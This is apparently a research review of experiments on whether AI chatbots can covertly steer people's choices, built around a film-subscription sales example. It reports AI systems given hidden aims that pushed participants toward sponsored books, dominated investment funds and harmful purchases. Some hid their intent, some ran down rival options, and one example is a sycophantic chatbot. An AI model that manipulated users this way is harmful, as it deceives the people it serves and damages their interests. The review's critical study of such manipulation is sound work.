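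Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson raised a more basic objection in 2018. An advertiser on Facebook picks an audience, but Facebook's software then selects who in that audience sees the advert, favouring people who are likely to respond to it. The introverts who saw the advert for extraverts may have been quite different from the introverts who saw the advert for introverts, because nobody had assigned them at random. Any difference in sales might have come from who saw each advert.

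Matz and colleagues replied that Facebook's software was highly unlikely to explain their results. The results give this some support, because each advert did better with its intended audience. If the software had found better customers for one advert, that advert would have done better with both audiences. But the software could have found better customers in one audience than in the other, so this pattern makes the objection less likely without ruling it out. Ruling it out would require randomly assigning individual people to adverts.

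If Eckles and colleagues are right, though, that isn't very comforting, because it would mean Facebook's software was already matching adverts to people based on what they clicked on, without any theory of personality.

Knowing what someone wants may also be more useful than knowing how she responds to risk. *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a 2026 review of research on emotion and self-control, notes that how well a nudge works depends on whether the person already wanted the option. If so, a company with a lot of data about its users should probably spend its effort on choosing the right film rather than on tailoring the wording.

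### An opponent that learns

Prospect theory gives a seller one number to estimate for each person. A learning system can work without the theory by searching for whatever sequence of events leads people to the target choice. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, built such a system for three simple games. It is probably the closest early demonstration of what the covert-steering view describes.

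In one game, people repeatedly chose between a square on the left and a square on the right, and sometimes won a cent. The researchers worked in three steps:

1. They trained a neural network to imitate how people play, using records of 484 earlier players.
2. They trained a second program, the adversary, to steer the imitation towards one of the squares. This took far more practice games than any human would sit through.
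3. They set the adversary against 157 new people. The imitation followed each person's choices as they played, so that the adversary could anticipate the next one.

The adversary set in advance which squares would pay out in each round, but it had to give each square exactly 25 rewards over the whole game. People chose the adversary's target square 70% of the time, compared with the half or so that might be expected with equal rewards.

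It did this mostly through timing. It put rewards on the target when the player was likely to choose it, and on the other square when the player was unlikely to choose that one. This way it could use up its quota for the other square without the player seeing most of those rewards. If the player started choosing the other square, it briefly put rewards on the target more often to draw them back.

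The adversary needed a good model of how people learn. A version trained against a standard learning algorithm steered simulated human players to the target only 58% of the time, compared with 76% for the version trained on human data. But the researchers didn't compare their adversary with the best fixed reward schedule for everyone, so it isn't clear how much it gained from adapting to each individual. In a second game, where people had to press a key for most shapes but hold back for a rare one, the adversary had no information about the individual player. It still raised the average number of mistakes from 9.5 to 11.7 by changing when the rare shapes appeared.

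The third game was about trust. A player could invest money with the adversary, the investment tripled, and the adversary chose how much to give back. When the researchers trained the adversary to earn as much as possible, it repaid generously at first, then less and less, and kept everything in the last round. When they trained it to make the two sides' earnings equal, it used early generosity to encourage investment and then shared the proceeds. The same method worked for both aims, which broadly fits the tailored-help view.

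This setup is quite different from selling a film subscription. People don't care much whether they click the left or the right square, but most have some idea whether they want another subscription. The adversary also controlled the rewards themselves and used no wording, while a company that can only reword an offer has far fewer ways to influence the choice.

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a more recent randomised trial that came closer to real decisions. 233 people discussed purchases and emotional problems with AI systems, some of which had hidden aims. The systems with hidden aims shifted people's choices towards harmful options. But a system with only a manipulative aim did about as well as one that also had established psychological strategies. The trial gives no sign that adding the strategies made the AI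 more manipulative, though with 233 people it could easily have missed a modest difference.

### What would settle it

A company could use the $5 discount to test for a crossover. It would measure customers' loss aversion with a few small choices for real money, repeat the measurement some months later to see how stable it was, and then assign the gain or loss message at random. If the loss message sold more subscriptions to both loss-averse and loss-tolerant people, the company would have no reason to fit this framing to individuals. If loss-tolerant people bought more after the gain message, the company could then test the fitted messages on new customers.

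A natural comparison for the second test is to give some customers the message that suits their own score and others the message that suits a randomly chosen stranger's. Any difference in sales must then come from the fit. In the earlier example, a company that guesses right 70% of the time would convert 9.7% of the first group and 8.5% of the second. It would need about 9,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

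But that comparison could also mislead. A company that guessed right only 55% of the time would convert 8.8% of customers with messages fitted to them and 8.5% with messages fitted to someone else. Its researchers could truthfully report that fitting works, although sending everyone the gain framing would have converted 9%. The test therefore needs a third group that gets the best single message and, as calculated earlier, about 27,000 people in each group. If the fitted messages beat the single one in a test that large, using only the data an assistant normally has, the small-gains view would be wrong about framing.

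## How persuasive language models are, and what knowing the person adds

A chatbot that sells film subscriptions might succeed because it is good at persuading people in general, or because it has information about the customer. On the covert-steering view, AI can persuade people in general and will get better at it by using information about each person. Researchers have tested general persuasiveness fairly thoroughly, though mostly on political opinions. The effect of personal information is harder to test, because researchers have to compare two equally capable chatbots, only one of which has information about the customer.

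### Against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough comparison of AI with skilled human persuaders. In its four experiments, 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations. In the three experiments about political opinions, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted for about 14 minutes with a human or an AI system without being told which, and then rated the proposal again.

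Other participants, the *active control* group, chatted with an AI system about something neutral. People may answer differently the second time just because they are asked again, or because a friendly chat has put them in an agreeable mood. The researchers used the control group to measure these effects and counted only the shift beyond them.

| Persuader | Average shift beyond the control group |
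|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI systems | about 12.9 points |

These are changes in the average rating, so 8.3 points doesn't mean that 8.3% of people changed their minds. Among people who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24–34% after talking to humans, depending on the group.

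All 56 debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four had been world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI systems still beat them by 4.6 points. No individual human in the first two experiments, debater or not, had an estimated effect above the AI average.

### Length and speed

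Forty-three of the debaters tried again after spending eight hours with a coaching tool that showed how far each of their earlier conversations had shifted opinion and what the AI would have written in their place. They then wrote longer messages and made more factual claims, but they improved by only about a point, which could easily have been chance. The AI was still 4.1 points ahead.

The gap between the AI and the coached debaters closed when the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' message length and speed. The debaters had averaged 54 words a message and taken about 95 seconds to write each one, while the AI had averaged 294 words and replied almost at once. With the limits in place, the estimated difference between the AI and the coached debaters was 0.0 points, with a plausible range of about 1.7 points either way.

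Hackenburg and colleagues therefore attribute the AI's lead to *throughput*, the amount of information it can deliver in a given time. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 under the limits. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far opinions moved. The number of accurate claims was a worse predictor. People were very bad at noticing when their partner made things up.

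The AI's lead was fairly even across different kinds of people and was statistically significant in 45 of the 49 subgroups the researchers examined, which is consistent with the small-gains view.

But the experiment doesn't prove that the claims persuaded people, because the limits changed length, speed and the number of claims together. A long reply that arrives instantly may leave people less time to think of objections. Telling a model to rely on information also doesn't always make it more persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models in experiments with 19,145 people. In the first experiment, that instruction made little difference to most models but cut GPT-4.1's effect from about 17 percentage points to 13.

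Chen and colleagues also compared chatbots with a campaign advert about immigration. The chatbots raised support for the policy by about 20 points, and the advert raised it by 13.5. The advert lasted less than a minute, while a typical chat ran to seven exchanges, so the format may explain some of the difference.

Being able to produce many facts quickly might not help the film company much, because few people need 37 facts about a film subscription and a notification has room for only one or two.

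Earlier research mostly found that AI and humans were about equally persuasive. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) showed that even older models could write messages that shifted people's views. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, December 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found an average difference between AI and humans of just 0.02 of a standard deviation, though results varied a lot between studies. The search for studies ended in May 2025, and the models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so this average describes an earlier generation of AI.

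### From opinions to actions

Most of the results above are about what people think, but an offer has to get people to act. Someone can agree that a film service is good value and still not subscribe.

In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues gave people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Beforehand, people chatted with Claude Opus 4.6, with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity, or with an AI about something neutral. Claude raised the average donation by about 21p and the canvassers by just under 7p. Claude persuaded more people to give, and those who gave donated more.

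This is a large advantage, but the stakes were low, and canvassers may do better when they can speak to people. The researchers didn't repeat the experiment with a slowed-down AI, so we don't know whether throughput explains the donations as well as it seems to explain the opinions.

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, April 2026) reports two experiments in which AI systems tried to get 14,779 British adults to support one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition. The researchers counted only those who completed every step. Compared with a neutral chat, a persuasive chat of about seven minutes raised the share of people who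 signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

The second experiment compared eight strategies. Giving people information about the issue was among the best ways to increase support for the petition, but it was the weakest way to get signatures, adding 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act added 21.2 points. The best strategy, which added 23.7 points, let the model freely combine all the others.

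The versions of the AI that shifted opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. The correlation between opinion change and signing was 0.05 across 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. With so few versions to compare, either result is compatible with a true correlation of 0.5. People who felt they had learned more also changed their opinions more, but were no more likely to sign. This finding is more convincing because it appeared in both experiments.

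For someone selling subscriptions, this means that a chatbot's record at changing opinions is only weak evidence of how well it will sell. The same limit applies to tests of whether personal data makes a chatbot more persuasive, since most of them also measure opinions.

Second, in the petition study, opinions shifted most among people who had not supported the cause, while the effect on signing was concentrated among those who already did. If selling works the same way, the film company's assistant would mostly push people who were already interested into subscribing. This could help someone who has been meaning to subscribe for weeks, but be a problem for someone who has been putting it off because she can't afford it.

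The combined strategy is weak evidence for tailoring. It let the model choose techniques to suit the conversation, but it beat the best single technique by only 2.5 points, and that gain may have come from using more techniques rather than from choosing the right ones. The researchers didn't test which explanation was correct.

The effects of persuasion also fade. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could detect no effect on a new decision about donating after about four and a half months. Fading matters less to a company selling a subscription that renews automatically, because the customer has to agree only once, than to a political campaign that needs the change to last until polling day.

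### What personal data add

The most quoted evidence that personal data help AI persuade people comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). In this study, 900 people took part in short debates against either another person or GPT-4, and some opponents received sociodemographic data about the participant. When AI and humans were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 with these data was more persuasive 64.4% of the time, which corresponds to 81.2% higher odds of agreement.

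That figure comes from comparing GPT-4 with personal data to humans without it, so it combines the effect of the data with the effect of using GPT-4 instead of a human. Comparing GPT-4 with and without the data isolates the data's effect. The original article reported that this difference was statistically significant, but in September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) explained in *Author Correction* that they had made a calculation error and the difference was not significant. The data raised the odds by an estimated 48.7%, with a plausible range from a fall of 2.9% to a rise of 127.6%. The study was too small to tell whether the data made a big difference or none at all.

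Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, published in Science in 2025, had far more participants. They put 76,977 people in conversation with one of 19 models, on 707 political issues. They tried three ways of using personal data:

- They put the person's initial rating and written reasons for it into the model's instructions.
- They trained models on conversations that came with this information and nine further facts, such as age, gender and party.
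- They had a second model use the same information to pick, from at least 12 possible replies, the one most likely to persuade that person.

On average, personal data added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5 points, an increase of about 5%. The plausible range was 0.22 to 0.64 points, so the gain was probably real, but no method in any experiment added more than a point.

Other changes increased persuasion much more. Telling the model to give people information added 2.3 points over just telling it to be persuasive. Using a second model to choose persuasive replies added another 2.3 points for freely available models, though less for the leading commercial ones. There was a 3.5-point gap between two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in how OpenAI had trained them after the initial stage. A company that wanted a more persuasive chatbot would therefore gain more by improving the chatbot's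 training and instructions than by buying data about its customers.

Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts found in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* that tailoring by GPT-4 made no reliable difference to how persuasive its messages were. The finding held up when the model used more personal characteristics, or different ones. They suggest that the best case for a policy may be the same for nearly everyone. Another explanation they offer is that GPT-4 may be wrong about what people of a given age, sex or party believe, in which case a better model could gain more from the same data. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agreed with Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz's warning against reading too much into the result. They had expected their findings to be a lower bound on what such targeting can do.

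In four studies with 1,788 people, Matz, Teeny and colleagues reported that messages ChatGPT wrote to suit people's psychological profiles, such as their personality or political outlook, influenced them more than messages that ignored the profile. Much of the evidence came from ratings of how persuasive the messages seemed, but the researchers also measured how much people were willing to pay or donate, which is closer to what a seller cares about.

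A message fitted to its reader can still fail to persuade, however. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) gave 835 people texts on ten political issues. GPT-4's texts, written to fit each reader's profile, moved opinions no more than a neutral text did. Training a smaller model on persuasive arguments raised its effect by 0.30 of a standard deviation. The researchers personalised the texts from every model, so their results can't show what the profiles added. They also chose their sample size using the 81.2% figure from the GPT-4 debates.

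Personalising a chatbot may at first make people less inclined to take its advice. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot every day for five days. One version used answers from a long questionnaire, another remembered earlier conversations, and a third did neither. After the first session, people using either personalised version were less inclined to take its advice than those using the third. The version with a memory had no earlier conversations to draw on yet, so its instructions to be personal may have been enough to put people off. The gap had narrowed considerably by the fifth day.

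Over the five days, the rate at which people revealed personal details also grew faster with the version that had a memory. This slightly supports Teeny's worry that chatbots could get people to disclose more. But personalisation didn't make people feel closer to the chatbot. They grew closer to all three versions at about the same rate, apparently just from using them.

### When the profile is wrong

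A real company will sometimes misjudge its customers, and few experiments measure the effect of such mistakes. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) reports two that do, with 658 and 642 Americans. Each person saw six short posts from cancer charities and could divide a 10-cent bonus among the charities and themselves. Humans wrote half of the posts and GPT-4.5 wrote the other half. Some posts were generic, some were tailored to the reader's age, sex, politics and religiosity, and some were tailored to a person who was the opposite on all four.

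In the first experiment, tailoring a post correctly didn't raise donations compared with a generic post, and tailoring it wrongly reduced them. The evidence for these differences was weaker in a second analysis that accounted for money given to one charity being unavailable to the others. In the second experiment, correctly tailored posts received 13.7% of the bonus, generic ones 11.1% and wrongly tailored ones 11.0%.

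The two experiments have opposite implications for a fundraiser. In the first, tailoring gains nothing when the profile is right and loses money when it is wrong, so it is never worth doing. In the second, mistakes lose almost nothing, so tailoring raises more money even if the charity gets only about 4% of profiles right. Neither result is a safe basis for a decision. Few companies would be wrong about all four traits at once, so the experiments probably exaggerate the harm from an ordinary mistake. And because participants had a fixed bonus and saw six charities on the same page, a tailored post could take money from the other charities without making anyone more generous.

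Unlike the donations, people's persuasiveness ratings in the second experiment were almost identical for GPT-4.5's tailored and generic posts, at 4.93 and 4.94 out of 7. The donation figures combine human and AI posts, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but they are another reason not to judge tailoring by asking people how persuasive a message was.

### Predicting who will change their mind

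To tailor a pitch well, a system has to predict how a person will respond. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Hidden Puppet Master* with a dataset called PUPPET. They had 1,035 people in the United States and Britain ask GPT-4o for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing. In some conversations, the chatbot had a hidden aim, either harmful, such as encouraging unnecessary spending, or helpful, such as pointing out cheaper options. In some, it also had the person's profile. People rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

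The researchers then gave four language models the transcript and the first rating, and asked them to predict the second. The correlation between predicted and actual shifts ranged from 0.38 to 0.46, so the best model explained about a fifth of the variation. The actual shifts had a standard deviation of about 22 points, which is the typical error from guessing the average shift for everyone. The best model's typical error was about 20 points.

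Adding people's demographics and personality scores didn't consistently improve the models' predictions. DeepSeek-V3.1's correlation rose from 0.38 to 0.42, but the other three barely changed, and two of them got slightly worse. The average shift was 3.3 points. GPT-4o underestimated it at 2.0, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 overestimated it at 5.5 and 6.1, even though Shen and colleagues say in their summary that models underestimate how easily people's beliefs move.

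The models had an easier task than a seller does, because they had already seen the whole conversation. The film company has to choose its words before the customer replies and, as with uplift, needs to know how she would respond to a different pitch. Newer models may predict better than these older ones, but PUPPET gives little support to the idea that a personality profile lets a model predict how someone will react.

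Existing tools for spotting manipulation did even worse. Shen and colleagues applied four of them to the conversations, and the only score related to how much beliefs changed was a simple rating of overall persuasiveness, with a weak correlation of 0.14. A conversation can change someone's mind without containing any manipulative language that a tool would recognise, and even heavy use of such language can have no effect.

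### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement arises because "personal data" covers very different things. Most of the studies used facts such as age, sex and politics, which millions of people share. Matz and colleagues used psychological profiles. In the headset experiment described earlier, Wei and colleagues used signals that changed during the conversation and found a large effect, but they had only 24 participants. None of the studies gave a model a record of when a particular person slept, what she spent and what she told her friends, as the film company's assistant has. The evidence for small gains is therefore good for demographics, but hardly any of it covers records like these.

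Studies also differ in how the model uses the data. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) distinguishes signalling that a message is meant for the person, telling her something about herself, and matching the content to what drives her behaviour. The film company could write "picked for you", write "you watched six thrillers last month", or quote the daily price because she is short of money. Someone might find the second message creepy and the third persuasive, but a study that combined these approaches would report only their average effect.

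The choice of baseline also matters, as it did for the personality-matched adverts on Facebook. As general persuasion improves, tailoring may seem to matter less, even if it works as well as before.

In a conversation, even a model without stored data about a person can adapt to what they type. People in the Science study exchanged about seven messages with the model, and the researchers measured only what stored data added to the effect of that exchange. They also found that a conversation moved opinions about 3 points more than a 200-word message from the same model. Some of that difference may have come from adapting to the person, but the conversations also contained more material and lasted longer.

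Most of these studies measured opinions. If opinions and actions respond to different things, the 0.43-point gain doesn't show how much personal data would help sell a subscription. Of the two donation experiments, only the second found a benefit from tailoring, and both involved a few cents.

### Separating the data from the conversation

Stored data might have added so little in conversations because people reveal much of the same information as they talk. For example, if a customer tells a chatbot that she is tired, short of money and the only one at work who hasn't seen the new series, she has given it most of what it could have learned from her records. If so, the small-gains view would be right about databases but would underestimate what a chatbot can learn by talking to someone.

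The film company could find out by making the same offer, at the same price and hour, to four randomly chosen groups:

| | Without stored data | With stored data |
|---|---|---|
| One message | Best generic message | Message written from her records |
| A conversation | Chatbot that knows only what she types | Chatbot that also has her records |

The company would have to put as much work into the generic versions as into the tailored ones. Otherwise, it would be measuring the quality of its instructions rather than the effect of tailoring. It would count subscriptions and check later for regret, as in the timing trial proposed earlier.

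Suppose that 10% of people subscribe after talking to the chatbot without stored data. If personal data help by the same proportion as in the Science study, 10.5% would subscribe after talking to the one with stored data. The company would need about 58,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the data help as much as the corrected estimate from the GPT-4 debates suggests, about 14% would subscribe, and 950 people in each group would be enough.

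If using stored data increased subscription sales in both the single message and the conversation, the covert-steering view would be right that knowing more about a person makes AI more persuasive, and the company would know by how much. If the data made no difference in either, even with sleep and bank records included, the small-gains view would have passed a much harder test than any so far. If the data helped only with the single message, customers would probably be giving the chatbot the useful information themselves during the conversation.

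To test that last explanation, the company could add a fifth group, whose chatbot answers questions but has to make the same points in the same order to everyone. If this chatbot sold as many subscriptions as the one free to adapt, adapting to the customer would have added little, whether the information came from her records or from what she typed.

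## Do people notice that they are being steered?

The user in the film-subscription example will notice the Thursday-night message, but she could miss four things about it:

- The assistant is trying to influence her, and isn't just passing on news.
- The message serves the film company's interest.
- Quoting the price by the day is a sales technique.
- The company fitted the hour and the wording to her.

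Someone can know one of these and miss the rest. Most people in a car showroom know whose interest the salesman serves, but they may not see which of his remarks are influencing them. According to the covert-steering view, people mostly resist an influence only when they recognise it, so it matters how much they miss. Researchers have mainly tested whether people notice an influence and know whose interest it serves. They have done much less research on whether people recognise the technique, and almost none on whether people can tell that an offer was tailored to them.

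### Two thousand people choose a book

The best evidence comes from the book-shopping study by Salvi and colleagues. In January and February 2026 they recruited 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books. Each person browsed a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles and picked one to receive. Some used an ordinary search page, and the rest talked to a chatbot that looked up five books at a time and ran on one of five leading models, such as GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.5. The software randomly chose a fifth of the books to be "sponsored", so a shopper who ignored the promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

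| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Reported any bias | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page listed them first | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot showed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% |
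| Chatbot tried to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% |

Telling the chatbot to persuade people made a very large difference, while just replacing the search page with a chatbot made little. The five models did about equally well.

The researchers measured detection by asking people afterwards whether they had perceived any bias or promotional steering. Those who said yes then named the books they thought the system had favoured. Detection accuracy is the share of those books that were sponsored, and anyone who reported no bias scored zero. The low scores come mostly from these people. Among shoppers who did report bias in the ordinary persuasive version, about 80% of the books they named were sponsored.

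These figures probably understate how much people knew. In the labelled version, the researchers warned shoppers that the chatbot would promote some books and marked those books on the screen, yet six in ten reported no bias. They can't all have missed the warning. Some may have thought that a shop that labels its promotions isn't biased, or that some promotion is normal. So few people (17.9%) both felt steered and could name the promoted books, but more may have guessed that the shop was favouring some books.

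The experiment had no generic pitch to compare with the fitted ones. Sponsored books were also chosen at random, so the chatbot couldn't promote the one most likely to appeal to a particular person. Timing never varied, because everyone had come to pick a book. So the study shows that a chatbot can steer people who don't report being steered, but not that knowing the person or picking the moment helps.

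### The earlier study with two novels

An earlier, smaller experiment had a similar result. In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*, Werner, Soraperra and colleagues (2024) gave 528 British adults ten minutes with a shopping assistant built on GPT-4, then asked them which of two Haruki Murakami novels they would buy. The researchers instructed the assistant to favour one novel for half of the participants and the other for the rest. Comparing the two groups, they estimated that about 36% of people would have chosen differently if the assistant had favoured the other novel.

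In this older study, 39% of people failed to notice the steering, whereas nearly 78% reported no bias when the newer chatbots tried to persuade them. The newer models may be subtler, but the older study also made steering much easier to notice. It used only two books and paid a £2 bonus for correct answers about the steering, and its instructions said that the assistant served a seller who preferred to sell some books over others. Of the people who noticed, 96% also named the right book, so they weren't just guessing.

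Noticing the steering didn't protect people much. It still had a clear effect on those who spotted it. The effect was somewhat larger on those who didn't, but the difference could have been chance. This fits poorly with the covert-steering view, which implies that recognition should make a big difference. But nobody assigned people to notice or not, and the assistant may have pushed hardest, and so most visibly, in the conversations where it was also most persuasive.

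### Hiding the persuasion makes it weaker

In a study by Salvi and colleagues, chatbots told to hide their intent sold fewer sponsored books than ordinary persuasive chatbots, 40.7% against 61.2%. To stay inconspicuous, they used fewer of the techniques that seem to work. The ordinary persuasive chatbots were 65 percentage points more likely to link a sponsored book to the shopper's tastes than another book, while the gap was 33 points for chatbots hiding their intent. Differences in technique and wording statistically account for over 90% of the drop in sales.

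So a seller has to choose between persuading strongly and hiding the persuasion, and hiding it seems to produce fewer unnoticed sales. If people who reported bias chose sponsored books as often as everyone else, then about 48 of every 100 shoppers in the ordinary persuasive version picked a sponsored book without reporting any bias, compared with about 35 in the concealed version. Concealment makes sense only if a customer who notices costs the company a lot, for instance by cancelling her account or complaining to a regulator.

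Sabour and colleagues found a hint of the same problem in their trial of AI systems with hidden aims, described earlier. They counted how many participants mentioned, without being asked directly, that the AI seemed to have a motive of its own. In the conversations about purchases, 13% mentioned this with the AI that had only a manipulative aim, and 29% with the AI that also had a list of established psychological strategies. The strategies did not lead to more harmful choices. Each of these groups had only about 38 people, so the difference in suspicion could easily be chance.

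### Faint praise

People watching for a hard sell expect to hear the product praised, but the best predictor of a sale was how the chatbots ran down the other books. A conversation was about 21 percentage points more likely to end in a sponsored choice when the chatbot attached caveats to all the rival books and none to the sponsored ones than when it treated them alike. The difference was 19 points for giving the rivals perfunctory descriptions and 12 points for linking the sponsored book to the shopper's tastes. The chatbots praised sponsored books in nearly every description, so the study can't show how much the praise helped.

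These are correlations, because the models' use of each technique was not randomized. A chatbot might have described a sponsored book more enthusiastically to a shopper who had already shown interest in it and would have bought it anyway. The result still helps explain why so few people noticed the steering, because a lukewarm description of a novel looks like an honest opinion. To see the bias, the shopper would need to compare it with the description the same chatbot would have written if that novel had been randomly chosen as the sponsored one.

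An assistant selling film subscriptions could steer a customer without saying anything false. If she asked where to watch a series, it could write a paragraph about its own service and half a line about a free one.

### Were the buyers unhappy?

After choosing a book, shoppers could keep it or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no reliable difference between the versions. The researchers then explained the experiment, revealed which books were sponsored and let people choose again between the book and the $1. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three persuasive versions. Among people who had used the search page, it fell by about 1 point, which could be chance.

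One defense of the chatbots is that most buyers stood by their choices. Of the people in the persuasive versions who had preferred their book to the dollar, about five in six still preferred it after learning everything. If the chatbots had pushed people into books they didn't want, more of them should have taken the money. Shoppers also rated the chatbots above the search page.

That is a reasonable reply, but the dollar test is weak. It measures whether someone values the book at more than $1, and she can value it that much while still wishing she had picked a different one. It also combines people who chose sponsored books with people who didn't. Most participants took the dollar even before they heard about the sponsorship, which suggests that many hadn't cared much which book they got, and people who don't care are presumably easier to steer.

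The chatbots also had little opportunity to do harm. The software drew each sponsored book at random from five that matched the shopper's request, so on average it suited her as well as the others did. A harder test would involve a company that earns more from selling a worse product.

### A fund that is always worse

In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), participants decided how much of an income of 100 units to invest in each of six periods, then chose between two funds that tracked the same invented index. One fund charged 2 units on each payment and 9% of the final value, while the other charged 6 units and 3%.

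For someone who invests all 100 units, the first fund leaves (100 − 2) × 0.91 = 89.2 of each payment, before any growth, and the second leaves (100 − 6) × 0.97 = 91.2. For someone who invests 40, the figures are 34.6 and 33.0. Both funds track the same index, so market movements can't change which one comes out ahead. Once a person has settled on an amount, one fund is therefore the worse choice whatever their tastes or attitude to risk. Economists call such an option *dominated*.

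Without advice, 63.7% of people chose the better of two funds. That share rose to 87.2% when a chatbot promoted the better fund and fell to 34.4% when it promoted the worse one. The chatbot promoted one of the two funds at random, and on average people chose about as well with its advice as without it.

Competent people were steered too. Among those who had invested enough for the second fund to be the better one, 87.7% chose correctly on their own, but only 48.4% did when the chatbot promoted the other fund. Human advisers working for a commission also steered people, though less strongly. The overall share of correct choices fell to 48.8% when amateurs promoted the dominated fund, and to 38.4% when a small group of professional financial advisers did. The gap between the professionals and the chatbots could be due to chance.

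People who received the bad advice rated their satisfaction at 3.75 out of 5, compared with 4.08 for the good advice, so customer ratings would be a very poor way to catch a dishonest adviser. But ratings are only an indirect sign of what people noticed, because someone can suspect an adviser and still find it useful.

Sabour and colleagues found something similar with other kinds of harmful options, such as a product that nobody could verify or a cheap one with hidden subscription fees. People discussing purchases moved to a harmful option in about 60% of cases with the manipulative AI systems, compared with 28% or 36% with the neutral one (the article gives both figures). In emotional dilemmas, the figures were about 42% and 13%. Most people still called the manipulative systems helpful. In the purchase discussions, 87% said this of the simpler one and 79% of the one with extra strategies,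 compared with 98% for the neutral system. But the decisions were hypothetical, and it is easier to accept a bad product for an imaginary customer. Every system, including the neutral one, also had the participant's personality scores, so the trial can't show what those scores added.

### Why labels help so little

In 1994, the marketing researchers Marian Friestad and Peter Wright proposed the *persuasion knowledge model*, which holds that people gradually learn what salespeople and advertisers want and how they try to get it. Recognising a technique changes what it means to them. A customer who sees that a shop assistant's compliment is part of the sale can discount it, argue back or go along with it anyway. The model predicts that a warning will change how people respond only if it helps them recognise something they would otherwise have missed.

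A label that only identified a chatbot as AI did not make it less persuasive in an experiment with 1,500 British adults, reported in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026). The chatbot argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. It moved opinions by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a label and by 13.1 points with a prominent "AI-generated" label. At least 98% of people in every group said afterwards that they had talked to an AI chatbot, so the label gave them almost no new information.

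A third group saw the same label plus the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method and the order to hide its goal. The shift fell to 6.3 points. This group was also more aware of the attempt to persuade them and argued back more. The researchers tested the instructions only as a whole, so it isn't clear which part mattered. Learning only that a chatbot has orders to hide its goal might be enough to make people wary.

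Knowing that somebody has a financial interest may not help people who can't tell which choice it favors. In one version of the fund experiment, Greubel and colleagues presented the chatbot as the bank's and told investors that another participant, playing the bank, would get a bonus depending on which fund they chose. They didn't say which fund would earn the bonus, so a suspicious investor wouldn't have known which way to correct for the bias. The chatbot was just as influential as before.

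The "Sponsored" labels in the bookshop showed the direction of the steering, but sponsored choices fell only from 61.2% to 55.5%. Allowing for the number of comparisons in the study, the true effect could be anything from a 15-point fall to a 4-point rise, so the labels may have reduced sponsored choices by more than the measured 5.7 points. The labels marked the promoted books, while much of the steering seems to have been in the descriptions of the other four. Some shoppers may also have understood the labels and still liked the promoted book.

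Warnings can also change what people think of a chatbot without clearly changing its influence on them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot that took their side. A banner warning that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong" made people trust it slightly less, but they felt just as understood. The warning had no reliable effect on how right they thought they had been or how willing they were to make amends.

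The researchers suggest that people weigh a warning consciously, while flattery works by making them feel understood. People may also assume that flattery works on others rather than on themselves. But the paper's title slightly overstates the results. The researchers had decided in advance that an effect of 0.15 of a standard deviation would be worthwhile, and the results on how right people felt are compatible with an effect of about 0.2, so they don't rule out a worthwhile effect. Similarly, in the headset experiment described earlier, learning about the body sensing lowered people's opinion of the chatbot but did not clearly reduce how far their views moved.

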